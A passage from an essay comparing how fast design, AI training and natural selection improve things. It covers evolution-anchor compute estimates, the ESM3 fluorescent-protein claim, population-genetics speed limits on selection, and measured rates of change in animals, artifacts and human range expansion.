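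Large populations of bacteria also waste trials, because helpful mutations compete with one another. A culture a tenth as large might therefore improve almost as quickly, making its improvement per trial nearly ten times greater. Low improvement per trial can mean that trials are plentiful rather than that the process uses them badly.

The two gains of 1% aren't obviously the same size either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to call one AI model a big leap and another a small step, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Different measures can even rank two models in opposite orders. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting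 text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored lower on an index of capability tests (137 against 149).

A growth rate and the strength of a bracket have even less in common than two AI models do. We can say that the engineer needed fewer trials for a 1% gain, but to say that the engineer was "eight orders of magnitude better at improving things", we would need a common scale for growth rate and strength.

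### Counting evolution in computer operations

Computation might seem to offer a common currency, since both brains and computers process information. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it in a draft report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six methods, the "evolution anchor", estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems had done since the first neurons appeared. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the sum:

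10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The first term is roughly a billion years, and the second is the number of animals alive at any moment. Most animals were tiny, so Cotra assumed the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

She used the result as a soft upper limit. If people can design learning algorithms at least as efficient as natural selection, they should be able to produce human-level intelligence with no more computation than evolution used. She gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

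Ahuja and Schmidt tried another method in 2023, building on a suggestion by the researcher Ege Erdil. They estimated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have supported at the efficiency of a human body, measured as the brain's operations per unit of energy in all the food a person eats. Their upper bound was about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, close to Cotra's figure, but their best guess was about 2 × 10³⁷. At the other extreme, a blogger estimated that simulating every atom of people and their surroundings for a billion years would take 10⁶⁰ operations.

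Those estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, partly because they measure different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation that brains performed during evolution from the computation we would need to simulate evolution. Luck may also have let intelligence evolve on Earth with unusually little computation, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate. Erdil thought a rerun could therefore need up to six orders of magnitude more computation, or no more at all.

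AI developers use far less computation. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. That is at least 15 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure and 14 below Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound. At the rate in Cotra's calculation, the world's animals would perform 10²⁶ operations in ten seconds.

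According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. A commenter there adds that the word "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more. Even ten times more would narrow the gap by only one order of magnitude.

Cotra's sum includes every worm that ever lived, though most of them survived or died for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as the computation needed to produce the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt give this as one reason to distrust the anchor, since AI developers do have that goal and can direct their computation toward it. The sum therefore doesn't show that AI developers are a hundred trillion times as efficient as evolution.

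Training also starts from what evolution and culture have already produced. Suppose a language model learns from ten trillion words, which took people ten billion hours to write at 1,000 words an hour. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. If the figure is 10¹⁵, the writers' brains performed about 3.6 × 10²⁸ operations in those hours, or 360 times as many as the training run. The writers had also spent years learning to write, and evolution took all of Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to produce their brains. If we count the operations behind everything the model inherited, its total is higher than evolution's.

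The two sums also differ in which failures they count. The figure for evolution includes every lineage that died out, but the figure for a Claude model leaves out the failed experiments and earlier models from which its designers learned how to train it. The designers also supplied the learning algorithm, whereas evolution had to produce one.

Even within AI, improvement per operation isn't fixed, because an invention's value can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

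The gap of 14 or 15 orders of magnitude shows that developers who already have human writing and human-made algorithms can train a very capable model with a tiny fraction of the computation that animals' brains have performed. It provides almost no evidence about how well developers would do without that writing and those algorithms.

### Five hundred million years in two experiments

One claim about proteins equates design directly with years of evolution. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) introduced ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. The researchers used it to make a new green fluorescent protein. Such proteins help jellyfish and corals glow, and biologists attach them to other molecules to track those molecules inside cells.

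A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this one folds into a barrel. Some of the atoms inside then rearrange to form the part that emits light. No other known kind of protein does this by itself, so a designer can't copy the process from another kind.

Hayes and colleagues trained the model ESM3 by hiding parts of the amino acid sequence, shape and function of known proteins and having it predict what was missing. To get a new fluorescent protein, they gave it the structure of a few amino acids from the core of a natural one and had it generate the rest.

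EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company's account of its own model, describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, several of the 96 designs glowed, including B8, which was unlike any known natural protein. B8 was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins and took a week to develop its glow instead of less than a day. The researchers then had ESM3 generate another 96 designs starting from B8. Several were about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, and the researchers named the brightest one esmGFP.

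*Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of 88 designs worked in the first round, though EvolutionaryScale gives the number tested as 96. That proportion is striking because there are 20²²⁹, or about 10²⁹⁸, possible chains of 229 amino acids, and a random one would almost certainly do nothing.

The estimate in years comes from counting amino acid differences. esmGFP has 229 amino acids, and 96 of them differ from those in the closest known natural protein, so 58% match. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ by about this much last shared an ancestor hundreds of millions of years ago. Hayes and colleagues used the rate at which these proteins have diverged to estimate that esmGFP's difference was equivalent to over 500 million years of evolution.

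But this distance doesn't measure improvement, because after two lineages split, their proteins accumulate changes whether or not the changes make them better, and many changes don't affect how the protein works. Spanish and Romanian took well over a thousand years to grow as different as they are, but a linguist who invented an equally different Romance language in a week would not have made a thousand years of improvements to language. The natural proteins in this comparison already glowed when their lineages split, and esmGFP is about as bright as they are. The 500 million years therefore measure how far the design lies from known proteins, and are little help in estimating how long natural selection would need to find an equally bright protein.

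The word "simulating" is also doubtful. EvolutionaryScale calls ESM3 an evolutionary simulator, arguing that it must learn how evolution moves through the possible proteins to fill in the gaps, but concedes that tracing the ancestry of a protein with no natural ancestors is "paradoxical". *Protein Evolution as a Complex System* (2024) objects that the model completed a protein around some key parts, whereas a true model of evolution could predict how a sequence will change in future. In tests reported in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, ESM3's internal representations of proteins agreed with evolutionary models less often than those of its predecessor, ESM2. The preprint of *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* said that the models could act as simulators. The abstract published in *Science* under the same title instead describes them as "trained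 at scale on evolutionary data", which is more accurate.

ESM3 trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, which natural selection had already tested in living things. The training used about 10²⁴ operations. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* notes that the model does not explicitly represent the physical constraints on proteins and is often biased towards known families. ESM3 found a working design in a region of sequences that no known organism uses, but it drew on billions of evolved examples and the core of a protein that already glowed.

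ESM3 compares more favourably with earlier protein engineers, because they too could use natural fluorescent proteins. According to EvolutionaryScale, laboratory methods and machine learning had previously produced working variants that differed from natural proteins in up to about 20% of the sequence. esmGFP differs in 42%. This shows an advance in designing proteins far from natural ones, without any need to convert the difference into years of evolution.

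### What a fair comparison would need

B8, which is dim, would make a good starting point for a fairer test. Two teams could each try to make it as bright as a natural protein, working in the same kind of cell with the same number of laboratory tests. One team would use ESM3. The other would make random mutations, keep the brightest variants and mutate those again. The difference between their results would show how much ESM3's guidance helped.

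The starting point matters because early improvements are usually easier to find, as they were in McNerney and colleagues' model of blind invention. The comparison unfairly favors natural selection if a population has just moved into a new environment while an engineer is working on a product that others have refined for decades, and it unfairly favors design if the product is new and the population is already well adapted.

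Constraints are harder to match. Jellyfish have to make their fluorescent protein out of what they eat and stay alive while the protein changes, whereas a laboratory can supply purified ingredients and throw away the failures. The same difficulty arises when people compare the energy efficiency of birds and aircraft.

Even in the test with B8, ESM3 would have been trained on 2.78 billion proteins that the other team never saw. To help show how much that matters, a third team could use a model based on chemistry and physics and not trained on any evolved proteins. If it did nearly as well as ESM3, most of the gain would come from modelling how proteins behave, and if it did badly, much of the gain would come from evolved examples.

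Whether to count the time spent developing the knowledge a designer inherits depends on the question. To explain why human technology has outpaced evolution, we have to include the centuries of work that went into the beam formula. But we can leave out such earlier work when predicting how soon a builder will finish the next floor or a designer will produce the next fluorescent protein, because the knowledge already exists and takes almost no time to reuse.

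That saving shrinks as designs move away from what the inherited knowledge covers. Hayes and colleagues got ESM3 to propose proteins that shared less than 20% of their sequence with any protein in its training data, but they relied on another AI model to predict whether those proteins would fold.

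## How fast selection can work in theory

Whether the month-long culture of bacteria could match the engineer's 100 bits depends on how much information selection can add to a population in one generation. Since the 1950s, population geneticists have calculated limits ranging from less than a tenth of a bit to hundreds of bits. People have used the lower limits to argue that evolution has to be slow. Yudkowsky made one such argument, but it failed when he simulated it.

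### The cost of replacing a variant

In 1957, Haldane worked out how many selective deaths it takes for a better variant to replace a common one. A selective death is a death, or a failure to breed, that happens because an individual lacks the better variant.

Suppose a share *p* of the population has the better variant, and everyone else has an extra chance *s* of dying before they breed. In each generation, *s*(1 − *p*) of the population dies selectively, and the variant's share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the deaths by the growth leaves 1/*p*, because the other terms cancel. Adding this up from the starting share *p*₀ until everyone has the variant gives

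total selective deaths = ln(1/*p*₀) × population size

Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but spreads a variant in fewer generations, so total deaths depend only on how rare the variant was at the start. Each doubling of the variant's share requires deaths equal to 0.69 (ln 2) times the population, whether the share goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. A variant that starts at one in a million needs about 20 doublings, so the deaths total 13.8 times the population.

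In animals with two copies of each gene, a rare beneficial variant is almost always paired with an ordinary one. If each copy provides half of the advantage, the variant spreads half as fast for the same number of deaths. This doubles the selective deaths required to about 28 times the population size, close to the 30 that Haldane took as typical. He assumed that selective deaths might remove about 10% of each generation, on top of deaths from other causes. At that rate, one substitution (the complete replacement of one variant by another) takes 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

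Several variants can spread at once, but they have to share those deaths. An animal that breeds every 25 years would get one substitution every 7,500 years, or fewer than 700 in five million years, roughly the time since humans and chimpanzees separated. Biologists came to call this Haldane's dilemma. In 1968, the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that DNA changes too fast for selection to cause most of the changes, so most must be neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness. *Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) reports that biologists have had to re-evaluate that argument, but that neutral evolution is still an important baseline.

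In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report an objection to Haldane's calculation by the mathematician William Feller, who pointed out that it ignored changes in population size and that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated. Many selective deaths may also replace other deaths instead of adding to them. If a pair of birds raises ten chicks and the wood has room for two, eight will die whatever their genes are, and selection only affects which eight.

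### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, turned Haldane's cost into a rate of information. He defined genetic information by how improbable it would be for a result to occur by chance. A variant that rises from a share *p* to the whole population therefore contributes

information = −log₂(*p*) bits

Selection adds one bit each time a variant's frequency doubles, so a variant that starts at one in a million contributes about 20 bits by the time it has spread to the whole population. At Haldane's pace of one substitution per 300 generations, the population gains 20/300, or about 0.07 bits per generation. Kimura's assumptions gave a higher rate, about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals have accumulated about 100 million bits over the past 500 million years, which would fit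 in 12.5 megabytes.

In 1995, the theorist Robert Worden derived a limit that he believed held for any species, with or without sex. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it as

long-run gain ≤ about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

where *N* is the average number of offspring per pair. If a pair has 16 offspring and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which is worth three bits. With four offspring, the limit is one bit.

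Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species has gained one bit. The limit applies to all of a species' traits combined. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation for 100 million generations, their design could contain at most about 10 million bits. Worden concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains, with very little new design.

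A species can exceed the limit for a while. Suppose a mole's descendants had lost their eyes because a single gene switched off eye development, while the other genes for building eyes survived. If the moles moved back into the light, they could recover this complex organ within a few generations.

### How one death can affect many genes

Haldane counted the deaths for each gene separately. If ten genes each have a bad version that halves the chance of survival, and they act independently, an animal with all ten has 1/1,024 of the usual chance. In 1968, the biologists John Sved and John Maynard Smith separately pointed out that when animals compete for a limited number of places, each one's survival depends instead on how it ranks against the others. In the extreme case, called truncation selection, only the fittest part of the population breeds.

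Suppose there are 100 genes, each with a good version that half the animals carry, and, for simplicity, that each animal has one copy of every gene. The average animal has 50 good versions, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely animals differ, is 5. If only the half with the most good versions breeds, the breeders average about 54. All 100 good versions therefore go from 50% to about 54% in one generation.

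To get the same change with separate deaths for each gene, an animal with all 100 good versions would need to leave about 3,000 times as many offspring as an animal with 50. Only one animal in 2¹⁰⁰ would have all 100, so Haldane's method compares the population with an animal that almost certainly doesn't exist.

The physicist David MacKay extended this reasoning to whole genomes in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* places, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. MacKay found that each generation, a population without sex gains up to about one bit, while a sexual population can gain on the order of √*G* bits. With a million places, the standard deviation of fitness starts at about 500, so the surviving half has about 400 more good places than the population average.

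Both populations lose half of their members each generation. In the asexual one, offspring are copies of their parent apart from new mutations, so the descendants of the best individual soon take over, and selection then has few differences to work on. Sex keeps producing differences. Suppose two parents each have the good version at 500 of 1,000 places in the genome, but not the same 500. Their children will also average 500, with a standard deviation of about 11. Selection can keep the children with more good versions, and each death among the rest removes many bad versions at once.

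The bacteria in the month-long culture reproduce without sex, so their limit is about one bit per generation, or 300 bits over 300 generations. That is three times the engineer's 100 bits. The culture would reach this limit only if genes determined every death and useful mutations were always available.

A sexual population can't keep up MacKay's pace forever either. In his model, a million places would take very roughly 2,000 generations to all become good, and the population would then have nothing left to gain. His starting population also already has good versions of half the places. Worden points out that bad versions should vastly outnumber good ones in nature, and that finding the good ones takes many generations.

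Worden mainly objects that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A protein has to fold into a working shape, and one cannot trade a good part in one place for a good part in another and expect the protein to work as well. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails. He thinks fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any of its factors is zero, and calls MacKay's assumption "absurd".

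Selection can still exceed the one-bit limit when good versions multiply fitness instead of adding to it. If each good version multiplies fitness by 1.01, an animal with more of them is still fitter than one with fewer, so truncation selection picks the same animals as in MacKay's model. The objection is much stronger when a version is useless or harmful without particular others. MacKay's result is more plausible for a trait like height, where many genes each make a small difference, than for a new organ whose parts depend on one another.

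Worden also gives an example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten four-bit steps, each raising fitness by 2%. One animal in 16 has the right combination for a step by chance, and that combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half of the population. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He sees no way for sex to speed up the spread, but sex can raise the species' total gain because many traits can evolve at once.

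### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte limit

In November 2007, the day after the post that described evolutions as stupid, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used a one-bit limit to estimate how much useful information a mammal's genome could contain. The argument had three steps:

- Selection in mammals eliminates roughly half of the possibilities in each generation, so the whole gene pool can gain at most about one bit.
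- Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 simply spreads to about 10,000 animals before it does so. Biologists sum this up as "one mutation, one death".
- Copying errors affect about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation, so one bit of selection can protect at most about 100 million meaningful letters.

Each letter holds two bits, so the total is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about three billion letters, so this argument implied that nearly all of them were junk.

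Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the calculation. It simulated pairs of parents that each had four children, with the better half of the population surviving, but it did not produce the predicted limit. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program in a faster language and found that the information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If copying errors became ten times rarer, the genome could hold a hundred times as much information, not the ten times implied by Yudkowsky's argument.

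According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the mistake is to assume that each death removes only one mutation, when it can remove many. Suppose the average animal carries 10,000 harmful mutations. The number varies between animals with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so the half with the fewest mutations carries about 80 fewer than average. Selection can therefore remove about 80 mutations per surviving animal in each generation, and the population can withstand about 80 new ones per birth.

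Even if all three billion letters of the genome mattered, a human baby would have about 60 new mutations, counting both copies. By this calculation, the population would settle at around 5,600 harmful mutations per person. This assumes that the half with worse genes always dies and that accidents never kill anyone with good genes, so real selection would do worse.

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but still believed that evolution has some speed limit, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. He also pointed out that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes and that dogs are not obviously more complex than dinosaurs. These observations are reasonable, but they don't provide a number to replace the failed one. The formulas for how often and how fast a single mutation spreads still hold, because they don't depend on the 25-megabyte argument.

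In a comment under the post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested another way around the limit. He wondered whether a genome could use something like the error-correcting codes that engineers use to protect data, which spread a message over extra symbols so that it can still be recovered if a few are damaged. He thought it unlikely that evolution had found such a method.

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, found that sexual reproduction can have a similar effect. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and releases them, and a colleague catches one and reads its DNA. The maximum amount of information she can send this way measures how much selection can put into a fly.

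When the fitter half of a sexual population breeds, selection can make the genome carry up to about 0.11/*u*² bits of information, where *u* is the mutation rate. The genome carries the most when it is enormously long and selection only slightly favours one version over the other at each position. No single letter is then reliable, but together the letters carry the information. Without sex, the limit is only on the order of ln(*N*)/*u* bits for a population of *N*.

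For a mutation rate *u* of one in 100 million, the limit with sexual reproduction is about 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the six billion that the human genome could physically store. But the population would need to exceed about 1/(4*u*), or 25 million breeding animals, and many mammals have had far fewer.

### Limits that depend on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information by comparing how a population evolves with selection and how it would evolve without it. A position in the DNA holds two bits if selection would produce the same letter there every time evolution was repeated, because there are four possible letters, and zero bits if the letter would be random. Weak selection makes one letter somewhat more likely than the others, which is worth a fraction of a bit.

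Their limit is

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor *k* is 1 without sex, and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The proof covers several standard models of populations and allows for genes that interact or compete.

The limit is about *N* times higher than the early ones because Hledík and colleagues take chance into account. Suppose a new variant appears in one of 10,000 individuals, and selection is so strong that only this individual breeds. The variant takes over in one generation and contributes log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits. *C* is also about 13, so the population gets one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection only has to make a variant slightly more likely to spread than it would be by chance, and can yield up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Under strong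 selection, much of the difference in fitness goes into making the variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues gave each of 40 individuals 1,000 genes. The good version of each gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, even though the standard deviation of fitness was only about 4%.

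Geneticists infer a population size of about 10,000 for early humans. With *N* at 10,000, *k* = 2 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, about 9,000 times Haldane's rate. In a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

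A more recent calculation seems to give a much lower limit. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that treats chance in reproduction as noise on a communication line, puts the capacity at

½ ln(1 + *N* × *V*) nats per generation

Here *V* is the variance in the logarithm of fitness, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With *N* = 10,000 and *V* = 0.04, the limit is about 4 bits. According to the post, selection can therefore act on only a small fraction of genes at once.

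But this formula treats all the variation in fitness as a single signal. Suppose the same variation is spread evenly over 10,000 genes that parents pass on independently. If each gene acts as a separate channel, their capacities add up to about 280 bits, close to what Hledík and colleagues' formula gives with *k* = 1. The two calculations mostly differ in how they divide up the variation.

There is also experimental evidence against the early theory. Biologists evolved *E. coli* with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and found that Kimura's relation between information and lost fitness did not hold for the bacteria. They replaced his measure of lost fitness with regret, a measure from machine learning theory, which here means how far a population falls behind one made up entirely of the best type from the start.

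An example shows why regret has a limit. Suppose the best type begins as one in a million and each type grows independently of the others. The best type's descendants alone will always number at least a millionth of what the population would have been if everyone had started as that type, so the whole population can never fall behind by more than a factor of a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, the same number as in Haldane's calculation.

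The biologists also concluded that no other algorithm can consistently outperform selection in general. This weakens the case for design less than it seems to, because the conclusion concerns a population that learns only from how well its existing types do. A builder with the beam formula knows something about planks that nobody has tried yet.

### Information and improvement

Haldane's cost is still correct for a single variant under his assumptions, and the one-bit limit is roughly right for asexual populations that lose half of each generation. Neither limits sexual species in general, because one death can remove many bad variants. The limit from Hledík and colleagues does apply to sexual species, but it is too high to show that they must evolve slowly, so their actual speed has to be measured.

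Even an exact limit on genetic information would not limit how much better an organism could become. The black variant of the peppered moth made a large difference to survival, and it contributed about 20 bits if it started at one in a million and spread to nearly every moth. A variant that slightly improved the moths' digestion would have contributed as many bits if it had spread as far. If Worden is right about the human brain, a small amount of new information was enough to make people far better at designing things than other primates.

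The same is true of design. Choosing whether to lay a plank flat or on its edge is a one-bit decision, and laying it on its edge makes the floor 16 times as stiff.

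## Measured rates of change in organisms, tools and technologies

Biologists usually measure how fast organisms change by comparing the average size of a simple trait, such as beak depth or tooth length, at two dates. Archaeologists can do the same with arrowheads and cooking pots, which allows a direct comparison between rates of change in organisms and artifacts.

### Darwins and haldanes

Haldane proposed the most common unit in 1949 and named it the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years:

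rate in darwins = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁) / time in millions of years

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end. Suppose the average beak in a population of finches deepens from 10 to 10.2 millimetres in a year. The natural logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0198, and a year is a millionth of a million years, so the beaks are changing at 19,800 darwins, a rate that could not last long.

The other unit, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. If beak depth in this population has a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres and the finches breed once a year, the same change is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 haldanes. This is often the better unit for studying selection, which acts once per generation and only on existing differences. But comparisons between animals and tools mostly use darwins, because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and the length of a generation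 is unknown for tools such as arrowheads.

### Why longer intervals give slower rates

In 1983, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval between measurements gets longer. The anthropologist Charles Perreault discusses two main explanations in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). One is that long intervals average over reversals. If finches' beaks deepen by 2% in a dry year and shrink back in the next wet one, the rate is about 20,000 darwins over either year and zero over both. The other is that a beak's size stays within a certain range however long the interval, because the bird has to crack seeds with it.

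A trait that grew steadily would have the same rate of change over any interval. If it wandered at random, its net change would grow with the square root of time, so the rate over 1,000 years would be about 32 times lower than the rate over one year. If it only fluctuated around a fixed size, the rate would be about 1,000 times lower. In Perreault's data, the typical rate over 1,000 years is about 240 times lower than over one year for animals and about 63 times lower for tools, so both fall between random wandering and fluctuation around a fixed size.

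Measuring rates of change over different intervals can badly distort a comparison. In Perreault's statistical model, tools measured a century apart change about 5,500 times as fast as animals measured a million years apart, but less than four times as fast as animals also measured a century apart. Most of culture's apparent advantage in the first comparison comes from the difference in intervals.

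### Arrowheads, pots and animals

Perreault collected 573 rates of change for artifacts, mostly from North America. They cover 32 kinds of measurement, including the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots, the depth of pit houses and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for living and fossil animals, taken from earlier collections. He left out animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed.

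Before correcting for the time interval, the artifacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187. Perreault fitted a model relating each kind of rate to the interval, to compare them over equal periods. Over about a month, the rates were the same, and both artifacts and animals typically changed by around 1%. Over one year, artifacts changed about 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 349 darwins for artifacts and 61 for animals, a ratio of 5.7. At those rates, a typical artifact grew or shrank by a factor of 1.42 in that time, and a typical animal trait by a factor of 1.06.

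These ratios are much smaller than the fiftyfold difference that Boyd and colleagues cite from Perreault, partly because many of the animals breed within months, while people take about 20 years. Perreault therefore also calculated change per generation, counting 20 years as one generation for artifacts and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times are poorly known. In his fitted model, culture then changes about 35 times faster over one year and 42 times faster over 1,000 years. The ratio reaches 50 over a million years, which is probably where the fiftyfold figure comes from.

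The smaller ratios are better for judging whether people or animals can keep up with a changing climate, because the climate changes at the same speed for both. The larger ratios compare cultural change with the genetic evolution we would expect in an animal that breeds as slowly as humans do.

Perreault thinks his data may understate fast cultural change. If the pots at a site suddenly look different, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in, so abrupt changes tend to be missing from the record. Some of the fastest changes in animals may also be effects of diet or weather on how individuals grow, rather than genetic change. Correcting for either would widen the gap between cultural and biological rates. But some traditions barely change. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

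### Pop songs, novels and cars

In 2020, Armand Leroi, Ben Lambert and colleagues reported that most of the animals they studied were changing about as fast as songs, novels, medical articles and cars, which seems to contradict Perreault's result. The songs came from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, the novels from 1840 to 1890, and the articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008. The cars were sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), the researchers tracked features such as the musical content of the songs, the topics of the articles and the size of the cars. They compared these with a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths.

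The animals were not typical, though. Scientific American quotes the study's remark that biologists had examined them "precisely in the hope" of watching evolution happen over decades. The study suggests these animals are close to the upper limit for how fast organisms evolve. A fairer summary might be that ordinary modern culture changes about as fast as some of the fastest-evolving animals ever measured.

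Perreault objected in Inside Science that the animals in the study breed about once a year. He thought the study should have estimated how fast they would evolve if they lived as long as we do. An animal that changed by the same amount per generation but bred only every 20 years would change 20 times more slowly per year. Equal rates per year would therefore mean that culture changed about 20 times faster than we would expect a species like ours to evolve genetically. This factor is reasonably close to Perreault's own figures.

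Leroi agreed that even the slowest artifacts in the study change faster than human bodies do. But he defended the comparison with short-lived animals, because a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, and each takes about a year to write, record and release. The two mostly agree about the data but differ over whether a cultural generation should be measured as a human generation or as the time it takes to make the next song.

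The result also depends heavily on which feature the researchers measure. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (Schneider and Gros, 2019) found that the number of albums reaching the top rose from roughly a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades. Leroi's team measured the music itself, which can change slowly even while albums replace one another faster. Similarly, if a medical journal publishes articles on heart disease for fifty years, a count of its topics will show little change even if the treatment improves enormously.

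Leroi's team had no suitable data on computers or phones, the examples most people have in mind when they say that technology outpaces evolution. Leroi expected these to be evolving very fast compared with animals.

### How quickly people filled the world

Perreault (2026) has since tried a measure that does not depend on the size of any particular object, asking in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* how long a typical group of mammals would need to spread over as much land as humans have.

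Mammals usually have to adapt before they can live in a new climate. A group of related species that covers both deserts and tundra has therefore probably adapted a lot, and the area it covers roughly indicates how much. Perreault combined range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals by genus, family and order, which are successively larger groups of relatives. He then calculated how a group's range grows with its age, its number of species and the variety of its members' body sizes.

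Humans live on about 51 million square miles of land. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports that, based on these relationships, a typical group of mammals would need 88 million years to cover that area and would split into about 2,200 species along the way. *Homo sapiens* did it in about 300,000 years as one species. Dividing 88 million by 300,000 gives 293, which is rounded to 300 in the headline.

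Range is an imperfect proxy for adaptation. Older species tend to have larger ranges, according to *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals*, which examined 26,345 lineages, but the relationship is modest. *Evolutionary and ecological success is decoupled in mammals* lists other factors that could affect how much land a group covers. Large animals can travel farther, and some regions have had better connections to the rest of the world. A group with more species would also tend to cover more land even if its species were scattered at random. Some of the 88 million years may therefore have passed before land bridges allowed animals to spread, whereas people could cross water by boat.

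The human half of the ratio depends on when the expansion is taken to have begun. Boyd and colleagues date the expansion across the globe to the last 60,000 years, which would mean people spread almost 1,500 times faster than typical mammals. But earlier human species had reached Asia with stone tools by nearly two million years ago. If their spread was part of the same process, the factor falls to about 45. A lead of one or two orders of magnitude therefore seems fairly well supported, but the figure of 300 is only a rough estimate.

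*How humans took over the planet*, Arizona State University's publicity for the study, puts the range of a typical wild mammal species at 64 square miles, which is almost certainly wrong. The grid data in *Species Richness and Range Size of the Terrestrial Mammals of the World* imply an average of more than 800,000 square miles, although a few very widespread species pull that average up. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* found that mammal ranges are on average nearly 250 times as large as the territories of groups that share a language and culture. If mammal ranges averaged 64 square miles, such a group's territory would be about a quarter of a square mile. The university may have left out the word "thousand".

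Those small territories are part of Perreault's explanation. Humans live almost everywhere, but each group specialises in its own surroundings, and hunters from the Kalahari might not survive long in Greenland. Other mammals usually have to split into separate species to specialise that much, whereas neighbouring human groups can do it while still having children together.

Perreault attributes the speed to culture. Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, agrees that culture was probably a key factor, but told Scientific American that the decisive advantage could instead have been cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of them. The ratio compares humans with other mammals, and humans differ from them in all of these ways.

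### Technologies that improve every year

Rates of change for arrowheads and pots are a poor guide to the technologies that Leroi's team left out. Economists and engineers measure progress in those technologies by plotting performance or cost over decades. In 2016, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond modelled the costs of 53 technologies as falling by a roughly constant percentage a year, with random ups and downs. The engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues found that performance in 28 fields improved steadily, by about 3% to 65% a year depending on the field.

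Computer chips are the best-known case, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years for decades. In darwins, that is

ln(2) / 0.000002 ≈ 347,000

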